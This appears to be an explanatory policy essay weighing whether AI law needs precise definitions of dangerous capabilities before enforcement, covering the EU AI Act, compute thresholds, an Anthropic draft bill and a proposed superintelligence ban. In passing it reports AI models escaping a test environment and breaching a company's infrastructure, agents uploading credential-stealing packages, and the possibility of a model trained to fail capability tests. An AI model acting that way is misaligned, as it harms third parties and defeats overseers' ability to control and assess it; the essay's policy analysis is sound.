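# Must the law define dangerous AI capabilities before it can be enforced?

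## The legal terms on which the dispute turns

Several governments have passed or proposed laws aimed at AI systems that could cause mass harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a major cyberattack or escaping the control of the people who run them. Specialists call these abilities dangerous capabilities. A capability is what a system can do when somebody prompts and equips it properly, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. There is no agreed legal definition of how capable a system must be to count as dangerous. Lawyers, researchers and campaigners disagree about whether governments need one before they can enforce such laws.

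The disagreement becomes practical when a regulator believes a new model is dangerous and tells its developer to hold it back. The developer's lawyers will ask which words in the statute cover the model. If the regulator cannot point to any, it will probably lose in court, even if its concern is sound.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that legislators wrote the definition of that term for finished AI systems and never adapted it to the models underneath them. An incident counts as serious if it leads to death, serious harm to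 health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fitted the July incident, but "property" there seems to mean physical objects, and none were damaged. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI did report the incident. It did not report an earlier one, in May 2026, when its agents flooded a registry of software packages with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The institute suspects that uncertainty about the definition was part of the reason. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) had already noted broad industry complaints that many of the definition's terms were vague or undefined.

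### Four jobs for a definition

People who say that the law "needs a definition" may mean quite different things, because a definition can do four jobs in a statute.

A legal definition can decide who a law covers, but legislatures often define even basic terms badly. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) reviews one hundred legal definitions of AI from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies. It finds that a quarter of the jurisdictions used wording broad enough to include a sundial, and another third had no definition. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and finds no clear, consistent line between an "AI model" and an "AI system", although the EU attaches different duties to each. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) proposes basing coverage on the company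 instead of the technology, so that a statute would cover large AI developers much as American law already covers financial firms and insurers.

A definition can also trigger a duty to report, test or stop for those the law already covers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measurable capability levels, such as a system's ability to replicate itself autonomously, as triggers for a halt to development or for new security measures. It separately lists thresholds of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

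Legal terms also mark what is forbidden, and wording that is slightly too narrow leaves a gap for an adversary. The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty of the late 1960s wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space and banned placing them "in orbit". The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts that the Soviet Union developed a bombardment system that carried nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

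Finally, a definition can determine the penalty. Whether a killing is murder or manslaughter depends largely on what the killer intended, and the two carry different sentences. An AI statute could likewise grade offences by what the developer knew or how many people died.

One phrase will rarely serve all four purposes well. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, make the related point that AI policies target different risks and so merit different criteria for inclusion. California's law, for example, applies its incident reporting only to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and public data do not settle whether the internal OpenAI model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach passed that number. The model may fall outside the statute even though nobody doubts that it could hack, because coverage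 depends on training compute rather than capability.

### Four grades of enforcement

Enforcement, meaning the binding use of legal power, also varies in severity. A regulator can demand information, order a company to stop, impose a civil fine or, through prosecutors, seek criminal punishment. European law already combines several of these powers. For high-risk systems, the law firm Latham & Watkins describes measures ranging from warnings to orders, withdrawals and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

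For the purpose of definitions, the grades differ in how much harm a mistake does. If a regulator demands test results for a model that turns out to be harmless, the developer loses some staff time, so a crude definition is enough. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, used a simple threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers had to report to the government. A more exacting definition would have worked worse, because officials would have had to prove that a model was dangerous before they could obtain the test results that might show it.

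An order to stop is a heavier burden, though an official can lift it if the fear proves groundless. Broad wording is sometimes enough for measures of roughly this severity. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense designated the developer Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to permit certain uses of its model, and a majority of a federal appeals panel upheld the exclusion. The statute covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority gave "manipulate" its dictionary meaning, which does not require bad intent. The Institute for Law & AI objects that almost any deliberate design choice would qualify under that reading. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

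When the penalty is a fine or prison term, people should also have been able to find out beforehand what conduct would incur it. This requirement is strictest in criminal law, where the legality principle bars punishment for conduct that was not already an offence and courts are hostile to vague laws. Criminal law also usually requires proof of a state of mind. The institute thinks prosecutors could plausibly apply the main American computer-crime statute to break-ins by AI agents, but courts would first have to resolve hard questions about intent and corporate responsibility. It wants Congress to extend the statute to recklessness. A perfect definition of hacking capability would not help those prosecutors much, because it would not settle whose intention counts when software commits the break-in.

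### Rules and standards, before harm and after it

A speed limit is a rule because the legislature decides in advance what is forbidden, and a camera can detect a breach. The offence of careless driving is a standard, so a court must judge afterwards whether a particular driver on a particular road took enough care. Drivers can know exactly what a rule forbids, but they can also drive dangerously just under the speed limit. A standard covers more bad driving, but it leads to argument about nearly every case.

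California's reporting law requires developers to report a model that deceives them in order to subvert their controls only if the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The Institute for Law & AI doubts that any developer can make that judgment with confidence. It would like to replace the standard with a list of observable events, such as a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, that must be reported whether or not harm followed. It would keep one open-ended category, for anything the developer considers material to public safety.

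Laws also differ in whether they can be enforced before anyone is harmed. A food inspector can close a filthy kitchen before anyone falls ill, while a court awards damages only after a customer has been poisoned. The lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025) argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* that acting after the harm may be too late for catastrophic risks. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) She points to European data-protection law, under which a company can be fined for poor security even if nobody has broken in. Her other European example, product liability, fits less well, because a manufacturer can owe compensation without having been careless, but only once a defective product has hurt somebody.

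A standard, like a rule, can be enforced before any harm occurs. Police can charge a careless driver who has hit nothing, for example. Whether officials may act early is therefore a separate question from whether the law must contain a number, but much of the argument over AI treats them as the same question.

### One danger in three clauses

The choices are easier to compare on a single danger. Suppose a legislature wants to keep off the market any model that would give serious help with a cyberattack. It could write the ban in at least three ways:

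- **By outcome:** "No one may release an AI model that could contribute to a cyberattack causing 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage."
- **By capability score:** "No one may release an AI model with whose help a team of mid-level operators completes six of the ten attacks in the Schedule."
- **By training compute:** "No one may release an AI model whose training took more than 10^26 operations."

The figures for harm and compute echo real American texts. Six out of ten is an invention for the sake of the example.

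Under the outcome clause, an inspector who acts before any attack has to prove that attackers would obtain the model, that its help would make a difference to them, that defenders would not keep up, and that the damage would reach the stated sum. Such a sum is plausible. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, cites an estimate of $10 billion in damage from the 2017 NotPetya attack, which relied largely on two exploits. He also grants that a model good at finding software flaws might mostly help the people who repair them. After an attack, the inspector can count the losses but must still show that the attackers needed the model. A clause containing the word "could" does permit action before the damage is done, although Hernandez argues that a ban defined only by its ultimate outcome cannot operate until then. Early action would still be hard to support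 with evidence, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* judges risk even harder to measure than capability.

The score clause replaces the forecast with an examination. It borrows from Karnofsky's notion of a "limit eval", the hardest test of a capability that anyone could in principle run. For cyberattacks he suggests giving a model to operators typical of a moderately resourced state programme and having them attempt attacks, on partners who have agreed to it, as difficult as those of the best intelligence services. For a narrower skill, the discovery of new vulnerabilities, he would see whether specialists find them much faster with the model than without it, so an inspector would also need a reliable figure for their normal rate. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president. He also observes that the thresholds in companies'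 own published frameworks, Anthropic's included, leave much room for interpretation.)

If the operators complete six attacks, the inspector has proved the breach and doesn't need to show anything about future victims. Completing only four would prove little. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such results as lower bounds, because real users may get more out of a model than the testers did. Karnofsky concedes that success in a controlled test may not translate into greater danger outside it. The test also can't be run until there is a model to examine, so the clause suits a ban on release far better than a ban on training.

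A legislature can also describe a capability without using a score. One part of Executive Order 14110 covered models capable of "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". This definition is a standard, and an inspector relying on it would have to persuade a court of what "powerful" means.

Under the compute clause, the inspector has to prove only how much computation was used in training. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that rate for 150 days, would perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Purchase records, electricity bills and training logs would supply most of the evidence, and the developer can do the same calculation before training starts. The clause is attractive because the inspector doesn't have to prove anything about cyberattacks, but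 this is also its flaw. The Institute for Law & AI calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and better training methods will allow capable models to fall below a fixed threshold. American officials had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they restricted exports of fast computers by processing speed and had to revise the threshold six times within a decade.

### The strong claim and the weak one

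The demand that definition come first has a strong and a weaker form. The strong claim is that no binding enforcement of any grade is possible until the law contains a testable definition of capability. The weaker claim is that only punishment must wait for such a definition. The strong claim implies the weaker one, but not the reverse, and they require different evidence. A single information demand that worked on the basis of compute alone would refute the strong claim but not the weaker one. It is unclear whether large civil fines count as punishment, since a fine of 3% of a company's turnover can hurt as much as many criminal sentences.

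Writers on the subject do not always make clear which claim they are defending. The Institute for Law & AI states that a rule about a category of product cannot be effectively enforced without "some way to determine" whether a given product belongs to it. This is much weaker than the strong claim it resembles, because the compute clause would satisfy it. Hernandez comes closer to the strong claim when she argues that talk of an AGI ban remains rhetoric until someone defines precise thresholds for the capabilities that lead up to catastrophe. But she is writing about an outright ban and how easily companies would get round a loose one. Her argument does not show that a regulator must wait for those thresholds before asking a developer for its test results.

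There are three views on what legislators should do. Hernandez argues that they should first define the dangerous capabilities, precisely enough for liability to attach before any harm occurs. A second view is that they should enforce now under broad terms. The blogger tsvibt, who disclaims any expertise in policy, supports this view in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) by noting that murder trials already depend on intentions that nobody can observe directly. The third view is that legislators should enforce through measurable stand-ins, such as compute or company size, and define the capabilities later. Executive Order 14110 did roughly this when it set 10^26 operations as a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote something better.

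## The case for defining capabilities first

Hernandez, who has worked for multinational technology companies, expects lawyers at such companies to look for ways round any ban on AGI. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, she criticises proposals that define the banned system as anything that could lead to human extinction. Her reasons build on one another and together make the best case for settling the definitions before enforcement begins.

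### From extinction to precursors

Hernandez points out that if only extinction can trigger a law, nobody will be left to enforce it. The wording "could lead to extinction" would let the risk trigger the law instead, but the regulator would then have the same trouble with evidence as under the outcome clause for cyberattacks, and would also have to forecast something that has never happened.

She also expects legislators to copy the EU AI Act, which already prohibits some uses of AI, such as social scoring and the mass collection of face images from the internet. She objects that companies may still build the prohibited systems internally, that the main penalty is a fine, and that enforcement begins only when a system has been deployed and the harm is measurable. The last objection is overstated, because a company that scrapes faces into a database has broken the rule whether or not anyone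 can show an injury. The freedom to build internally is a more serious gap for AGI. OpenAI's models broke out during an internal test in July 2026, before any question of release arose.

Fines are weak because large companies can plan around them. Hernandez reports that data protection officers in Europe commonly reach this conclusion about privacy law. If a release would earn €500 million and the company sees an even chance of a €100 million fine, the expected cost is €50 million and the release goes ahead. Companies also employ lawyers to find out how much a rule lets them do. Multinationals, for example, arrange their affairs to avoid as much tax as they can without crossing into evasion, and can prove with audited books that they stayed within the law. She guesses that they get away with "maybe 80%" of what the law was meant to prevent. A treasury can tolerate that, but she does not think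 anyone could tolerate an AGI ban that companies had mostly avoided.

A better definition would not solve the problem of low fines, since a company can budget for breaking a precise rule as easily as a vague one. Hernandez accepts this and asks for heavier penalties as well. She also wants strict liability, under which the regulator would not have to prove that the developer intended the breach or was careless. She notes that American export-control law already makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended.

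Strict liability is the part of Hernandez's argument that most needs a definition. In a murder trial, the court considers both what the accused did and their state of mind, so an innocent person has two chances to be acquitted. Under strict liability, the court doesn't consider state of mind, and the wording of the offence alone has to separate the guilty from the innocent. If that wording is vague, a careful developer can't know how to stay within the law. Hernandez therefore wants the law to name precursor capabilities, the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, and to set a threshold for each, much as nuclear treaties fix quantities of fissile material. She suggests autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception, though only as illustrations. She predicts that if specialists don't supply such thresholds, politicians will choose whatever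 is easiest to measure, probably training compute, and the industry will design around it.

Hernandez is less absolute when challenged. One reader argued that waiting for an accurate definition brings the danger closer and gives the industry's lobby time to grow, so governments should start with an overly broad definition and narrow it as knowledge improves. Hernandez agreed that action could not wait for a perfect definition or for consensus among safety researchers. She told another reader that a hard limit on the number of advanced chips anyone may own would be imperfect and could be evaded, but would be workable, while she doesn't think a ban on "extinction-risk AI" would be. She therefore doesn't claim that the law must define dangerous capabilities before it can be enforced. She thinks an outright ban needs some limit that an inspector can check, and that a limit based on capability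 would be better than one based on hardware.

### Red lines without the lines

In September 2025, Nobel laureates, former heads of state and more than 200 other prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Hernandez observed that the call did not propose any red lines. A critic on the forum LessWrong wrote that it conveyed little more than a wish for good AI governance.

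The critic made the point by inventing three more red lines in the same style. They would prohibit AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial part of the population, AI that communicates anything inaccurate, and AI that takes water from communities short of it. The critic thought all three were terrible policies but could find nothing in the call that ruled them out. The organisers had separately published some examples, including a ban on deploying systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction. The critic replied that existing models had arguably crossed that line already, so it was unclear what a government should do after adopting it.

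One of the organisers answered that including a specific line would probably have killed the project. The core team had been unsure of the wording, the organiser thought some versions would do more harm than good, and the exact terms would have to be negotiated. This is a reasonable defence of a petition, which is meant to start a negotiation. But a regulator can't enforce a petition, and the answer shows that even people who badly wanted red lines had not agreed where to draw them.

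People may also sign the same sentence for different reasons. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most fields. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, has said that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed because he saw loss of control over AI as a national security threat. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. A statute that addressed Mullen's concern might not address Sanders's, and the coalition might break up if drafters had to choose between them.

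### Dean Ball's harmless superintelligence

Tegmark gave that account in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The host, Shapira, published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. The institute's statement would keep the prohibition in place until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably. Ball objected mainly that the idea was too vague to put into law.

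He argued that governments impose safety requirements on aircraft and medicines through statutes, so a ban on superintelligence would need a statutory definition, and that any definition legislators could agree on would also cover systems that people want. He asked the audience to imagine a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, compressed a century of scientific progress into a decade or less, and become better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous, although it would be hard to deny that it was superintelligent. He added that the Action Plan avoided the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" partly because its many authors could not be sure they meant the same thing by them.

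Tegmark replied that the law would not need to define superintelligence if developers had to prove their systems safe, which is an argument for enforcing the law now.

Ball's example does show that general ability is a poor measure of danger. A ban on systems that outperform people at most intellectual work would cover his imaginary mathematician, while a ban on systems that can copy themselves to other computers and resist being shut down might not. His objection therefore counts against banning superintelligence as such and gives some support to Hernandez's wish to name particular capabilities.

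The example is less harmless than he suggests, because he also supposed that the system would be speeding up AI research in meaningful ways. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework treats AI-accelerated AI development as one of four categories of catastrophic risk, alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control, according to Quartz (2026). So people who agree about what a system can do may still disagree about whether that capability is dangerous, and more careful drafting will not settle that disagreement.

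Precise wording does not guarantee a narrow ban either. A reader of Hernandez's post proposed banning any model that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was trained with more than 10^25 operations, or is expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. An inspector could easily apply these limits, but a high score on an academic test is no evidence that a model can hurt anybody, and the reader conceded that the limits might be far too strict or too lax. Another reader proposed treating every system as AGI unless it was verifiably incapable of becoming dangerous. Someone replied that a similar definition of a nuclear weapon, as anything not verifiably free of nuclear material, would include a glass of tap water.

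Ball's objection supports the case for definitions, but he does not conclude that legislators should write them now. He thinks useful standards grow out of experience, over perhaps a decade or more, as courts hear claims about actual injuries, companies and experts gradually agree on good practice, and governments turn that practice into formal standards. *Be It Enacted*, a proposal in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, would have the largest developers disclose how they evaluate and reduce catastrophic risks, and would leave actual harms to the common law. It would identify those developers by their annual spending on AI research, so it would not need to define capabilities to do so. His willingness to wait depends on how great he thinks the danger is. He put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%, and someone who thought it was 10% would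 tolerate much more overbreadth in a ban.

### Who chooses the target

Ball also worries about what officials would do with a vague power. In the debate with Tegmark, he imagined a law that required the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He would not support that law, but he would not fear the result, because he expected all nine justices to vote no. He then imagined a panel that included union representatives and other interested groups, told to consider whether a model might be dangerous, cost jobs or hurt the economy. That panel might well block a useful model. He argued that once such a power existed, established businesses would use it as a "cudgel" against technology that threatened them.

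A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 shows that the second panel is plausible. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article opposing the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that developers would have to submit their advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing and approval, and would be fined $1 million a day for deploying without complying. Ball called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The department would also collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include threats to critical infrastructure and loss of control, but also significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and "healthy labor markets". This list governs data collection, so it would not necessarily let officials refuse approval because a model might eliminate jobs. But they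 would have the power of approval under a statute that counts damage to the labour market as an AI incident.

His worst fear is a state in which a small group controls the technology and most people have little say over their lives. He thinks licensing makes this substantially more likely. He thinks a ban on superintelligence could have a similar effect, because researchers can't find out whether such a system is safe without building at least parts of it. A government would have to authorise a group to do that work, and that group would have a monopoly. This is an argument against bans and licences in general, and a precise definition would only partly answer it, because the definition can limit which systems need permission but someone still has to give that permission.

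The US government has already stopped AI models without a law that defines dangerous capabilities. In June 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* dates the suspension from 12 June to 1 July. Officials may have had good reasons, so the episode does not prove that they abused their power. But it came a few months after the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic under a broadly worded statute, and a company in that position has reason to want the grounds for a shutdown written down. The episode also counts against the strong claim that the law must define dangerous capabilities before it can be enforced, because the order was binding and halted the models for nearly three weeks without such a definition.

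### A bill that defines the harm

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill on the most powerful AI models. The draft is a good example of a statute that uses definitions to limit what officials can do. Anthropic has not argued that the law must define dangerous capabilities before it can be enforced, and its support for the draft does not commit it to that view.

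CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports the Bill's main terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the danger were foreseeable, imminent and large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's evasion of its developer's controls.

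The procedure is just as narrow. Independent evaluators, registered with the Department of Commerce, would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. To suspend the model, the department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The bill would bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In November Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

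These terms would prevent most of the misuse that Ball fears. An official could not block a model because it might cost jobs, and a president who disliked a company would need evidence and a judge to block its models. But officials also could not act against harms that the drafters left out or thought too small. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that fraud is not on the list. AI-accelerated AI development, which appeared in Anthropic's June framework, is also missing from the three grounds for blocking a model.

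Despite this precision, the draft's test for blocking a model does not define a capability. It works like the outcome clause in the earlier cyberattack example, with imminence added, so a model's examination score would not be enough to prove the department's case. The reported test specifies how large the harm must be but not how probable. A 1% chance of killing 10,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths, and judges could reasonably disagree about whether that is a "risk" of killing more than 50.

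The imminence requirement raises a similar difficulty. A model might give serious help today to someone who will need another year to produce a biological weapon. The government's power to act would then depend on whether the judge thought the help or the deaths had to be imminent. This is a milder form of the weakness Hernandez finds in outcome-based definitions, because people would survive a billion-dollar cyberattack and could change the law afterwards.

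Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to such criticism in a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the power to halt a model was substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He said the company had taken the thresholds from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. Mowshowitz wants to reverse the order, so that the government suspends a model at once and the developer then contests the decision in court. He argues that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, unlike most of the workplace and chemical hazards Cimino compared them to.

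Mowshowitz also objects that the Hugging Face breach would not have met the thresholds, although any reasonable person would want a developer to report such an incident. Cimino's account suggests that this is only half right, because he said the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, and he mentioned no minimum amount of damage. If so, the drafters used an observable event to trigger the mild duty to report and kept the large figures for the power to stop a model. That division is sensible because a needless shutdown may do much more harm than a needless report.

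Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft pretty reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in the summer of 2026. In comments that Mowshowitz collects in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock said the main weaknesses were the emergency shutdown power and the almost complete absence of rulemaking, a regulator's power to write detailed rules under a statute. He added that even someone who takes safety seriously might weaken both if they did not trust the executive, because these are the powers a president hostile to one company could most easily abuse. Without rulemaking, though, the department could not easily specify later which test results amount to an imminent risk, so judges would have to decide that one model at a time, probably in an emergency.

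### Designing around the list

The obvious objection to precise definitions is that companies will know exactly what to avoid. Readers of Hernandez's post argued about this using the American assault weapons ban of 1994 to 2004. One reader observed that campaigners had managed well with a short slogan and left the details to the statute. Hernandez answered that the ban worked as law because of those details, since the statute listed particular models, characteristics and magazines holding more than ten rounds. She thought campaigners did not need to recite such a list but should have one ready when a legislator asks for it.

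Another reader thought the list was the problem. Legislators wanted to reduce deaths without taking away hunters' rifles, some of which are more powerful than the weapons the ban targeted. According to this reader, much of the definition therefore came down to whether a gun looked military. A manufacturer could remove a listed feature and keep selling a rifle that fired the same ammunition just as fast. The reader concluded, without citing figures, that the ban had largely failed to reduce gun violence.

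The same reader made an exception for the limit on magazines. A gunman who has to reload more often gives other people more chances to stop him, so the rule restricted something that makes a shooting worse. To comply, a manufacturer has to sell magazines that hold fewer rounds, which is what the legislators wanted. The example is therefore evidence against listing features that have little to do with the danger, and much weaker evidence against precision itself.

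Precursor capabilities, if legislators choose them well, are more like a gun's magazine than its military styling, because removing them makes the product less dangerous. To avoid a ban on models that can replicate themselves, a developer has to build a model that can't, which makes the public safer. By contrast, a developer can get around a limit on training compute by training more efficiently, which doesn't make the model any safer. But a capability ban has this advantage only if the test detects the capability. A developer could train a model to fail the test while keeping the ability. Like removing a rifle's bayonet mount, that would avoid the ban without reducing the danger.

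A list can also miss a danger that nobody foresaw when legislators wrote it. The critic of the assault weapons ban wanted the American and Chinese governments to publish a long list of forbidden activities that also banned any new route to superintelligence. Hernandez thought a ban would fail this way, because companies would ask their lawyers, who work from the written text, to find a way around it.

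A lawyer in Tokyo offered some contrary evidence, reporting that the Japanese tax authority deliberately keeps its limits ambiguous and penalises companies that obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. According to the lawyer, the authority also publishes answers to companies' questions so that honest companies know roughly where they stand. Hernandez doubted that Europe could do the same without strict liability, and she feared that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. The Japanese example is one practitioner's impression, but it suggests that a vague rule can deter avoidance when companies expect the authority to enforce the rule's purpose. This approach also requires a great deal of trust in officials, which Ball and Bullock are reluctant to assume.

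## The case for enforcing before definitions are settled

Courts already convict people under laws whose key terms nobody can measure. The blogger tsvibt compares a ban on AGI to the law of murder, and also mentions laws against hacking, conspiracy laws, and restrictions on research such as cloning. If a company openly hired nuclear scientists to build a bomb and blow up a city, the authorities would presumably shut it down even if its staff had only done mathematics on a whiteboard.

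People who want governments to act now can also argue that the danger may arrive while legislators are still debating definitions, and that legislators can narrow a broad ban later. They can add that the law can make developers prove their systems are safe instead of making the state define danger.

### Hard to prove or hard to define

The comparison with murder is weaker than it looks, because intent to kill can be hard to prove but isn't hard to define. Jurors who are unsure whether a man meant to kill his wife still know what intending to kill someone means. Two engineers could see every test result for a model and still disagree about whether it was AGI. Careless driving is a closer comparison, because the court has to decide how careful the driver should have been as well as what the driver did. Judges can do this because everyone in court has a fair idea of how people normally drive,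 whereas nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence.

Conspiracy law avoids the definition problem by focusing on what people are trying to build. tsvibt suggests making it illegal to pay someone whose job description explicitly mentions making AGI. A prosecutor could then rely on the contract, without showing that the resulting system was AGI or even that a system existed. But companies could rewrite their job descriptions, and terms such as AGI and superintelligence are already used loosely. In his debate with Dean Ball, Max Tegmark complained that Mark Zuckerberg had almost made superintelligence sound like something to do with Meta's glasses. tsvibt also expects companies to claim that they are building a tool that is good at thinking and bad at acting, so the ban would have to cover general scientific tools as well.

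tsvibt doesn't expect such a ban to stop everyone. The claim is that it would slow the research down, because researchers generally want to publish their ideas and to do work that their society regards as good or at least neutral. A commenter on tsvibt's post offered a less encouraging precedent. American export rules for a time made it illegal to export strong encryption software intentionally, but the software left the country anyway. A law like that might buy some years. It would not reassure anyone who thinks that a single successful project could be fatal.

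### What waiting may cost

Ball wants safety standards to grow out of experience over a decade or more. When Tegmark asked whether that might mean after superintelligence, Ball answered, "Maybe. Yes." In the transcript Shapira published, Ball also conceded that the common law is a poor remedy for the worst disasters. If someone used an OpenAI model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt OpenAI and still recover only a small part of their losses.

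Ball would deal with some of these risks at physical chokepoints. A company that makes DNA to order, for example, can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a government can require this without defining a dangerous AI model. The approach is attractive for biological weapons because an attacker eventually needs physical materials. It offers much less protection against a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, since neither requires a laboratory.

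Tegmark accepts that societies usually learn from accidents, as when governments required seat belts and traffic lights after people died in cars. But he thinks this fails once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake would be unacceptable. For example, nobody may buy a hydrogen bomb on the condition that they pay compensation for any harm, and Tegmark may not start plutonium research in his MIT laboratory just by promising to be careful.

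Some evidence suggests that AI is advancing faster than lawmakers assumed. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. At that pace, AI will have changed a great deal by the time lawmakers finish a definition that takes three years to negotiate. The definition may already be out of date, which is a reason to avoid detailed definitions as well as a reason to hurry.

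The claim that opposition will grow is harder to support. One of Hernandez's readers feared that delay would give industry lobbyists time to organise, and the British MP Alex Sobel has argued that the threat grows the longer governments put off international talks. But support for restrictions also grew during 2026. Sobel belongs to a group of more than 125 parliamentarians who regard superintelligence as a security threat, and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed a ban in the United States. A legislator who waited from 2025 to 2026 gained allies but also faced more capable models.

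### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Starting with a broad ban and narrowing it later gives AI companies, which know the most about the technology, a reason to help write a workable definition, because they can't sell anything until somebody narrows the ban. If they may do anything until legislators agree on a definition, they gain from every year of argument.

Two bills from September 2026 show what this might look like in practice. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, covers both. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House), on 23 September.

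The Act would permanently ban superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports from the bill text that a system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first test would cover the harmless mathematician that Ball imagined if it also beat humans at most other things. The second test is about danger, but an inspector would have to judge whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity before any attempt.

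The wording changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar issued before introducing the bill, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that equals people in many fields is much closer to being built than one that beats them in most. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, shortens the first part of the definition to a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which as law would arguably be broad enough to cover a pocket calculator.

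The bill's broadest language concerns systems that are not yet superintelligent. Reason quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the list also includes the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

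This is close to the list of precursors that Hernandez wanted, and it covers internal use, which she had identified as a gap in the European law. But she also wanted a threshold for each precursor. Without thresholds, it is unclear how much help with research counts as "greatly" accelerating it, and "automate" has no qualifier. Even a poker program that bluffs could count as having the capacity to deceive humans.

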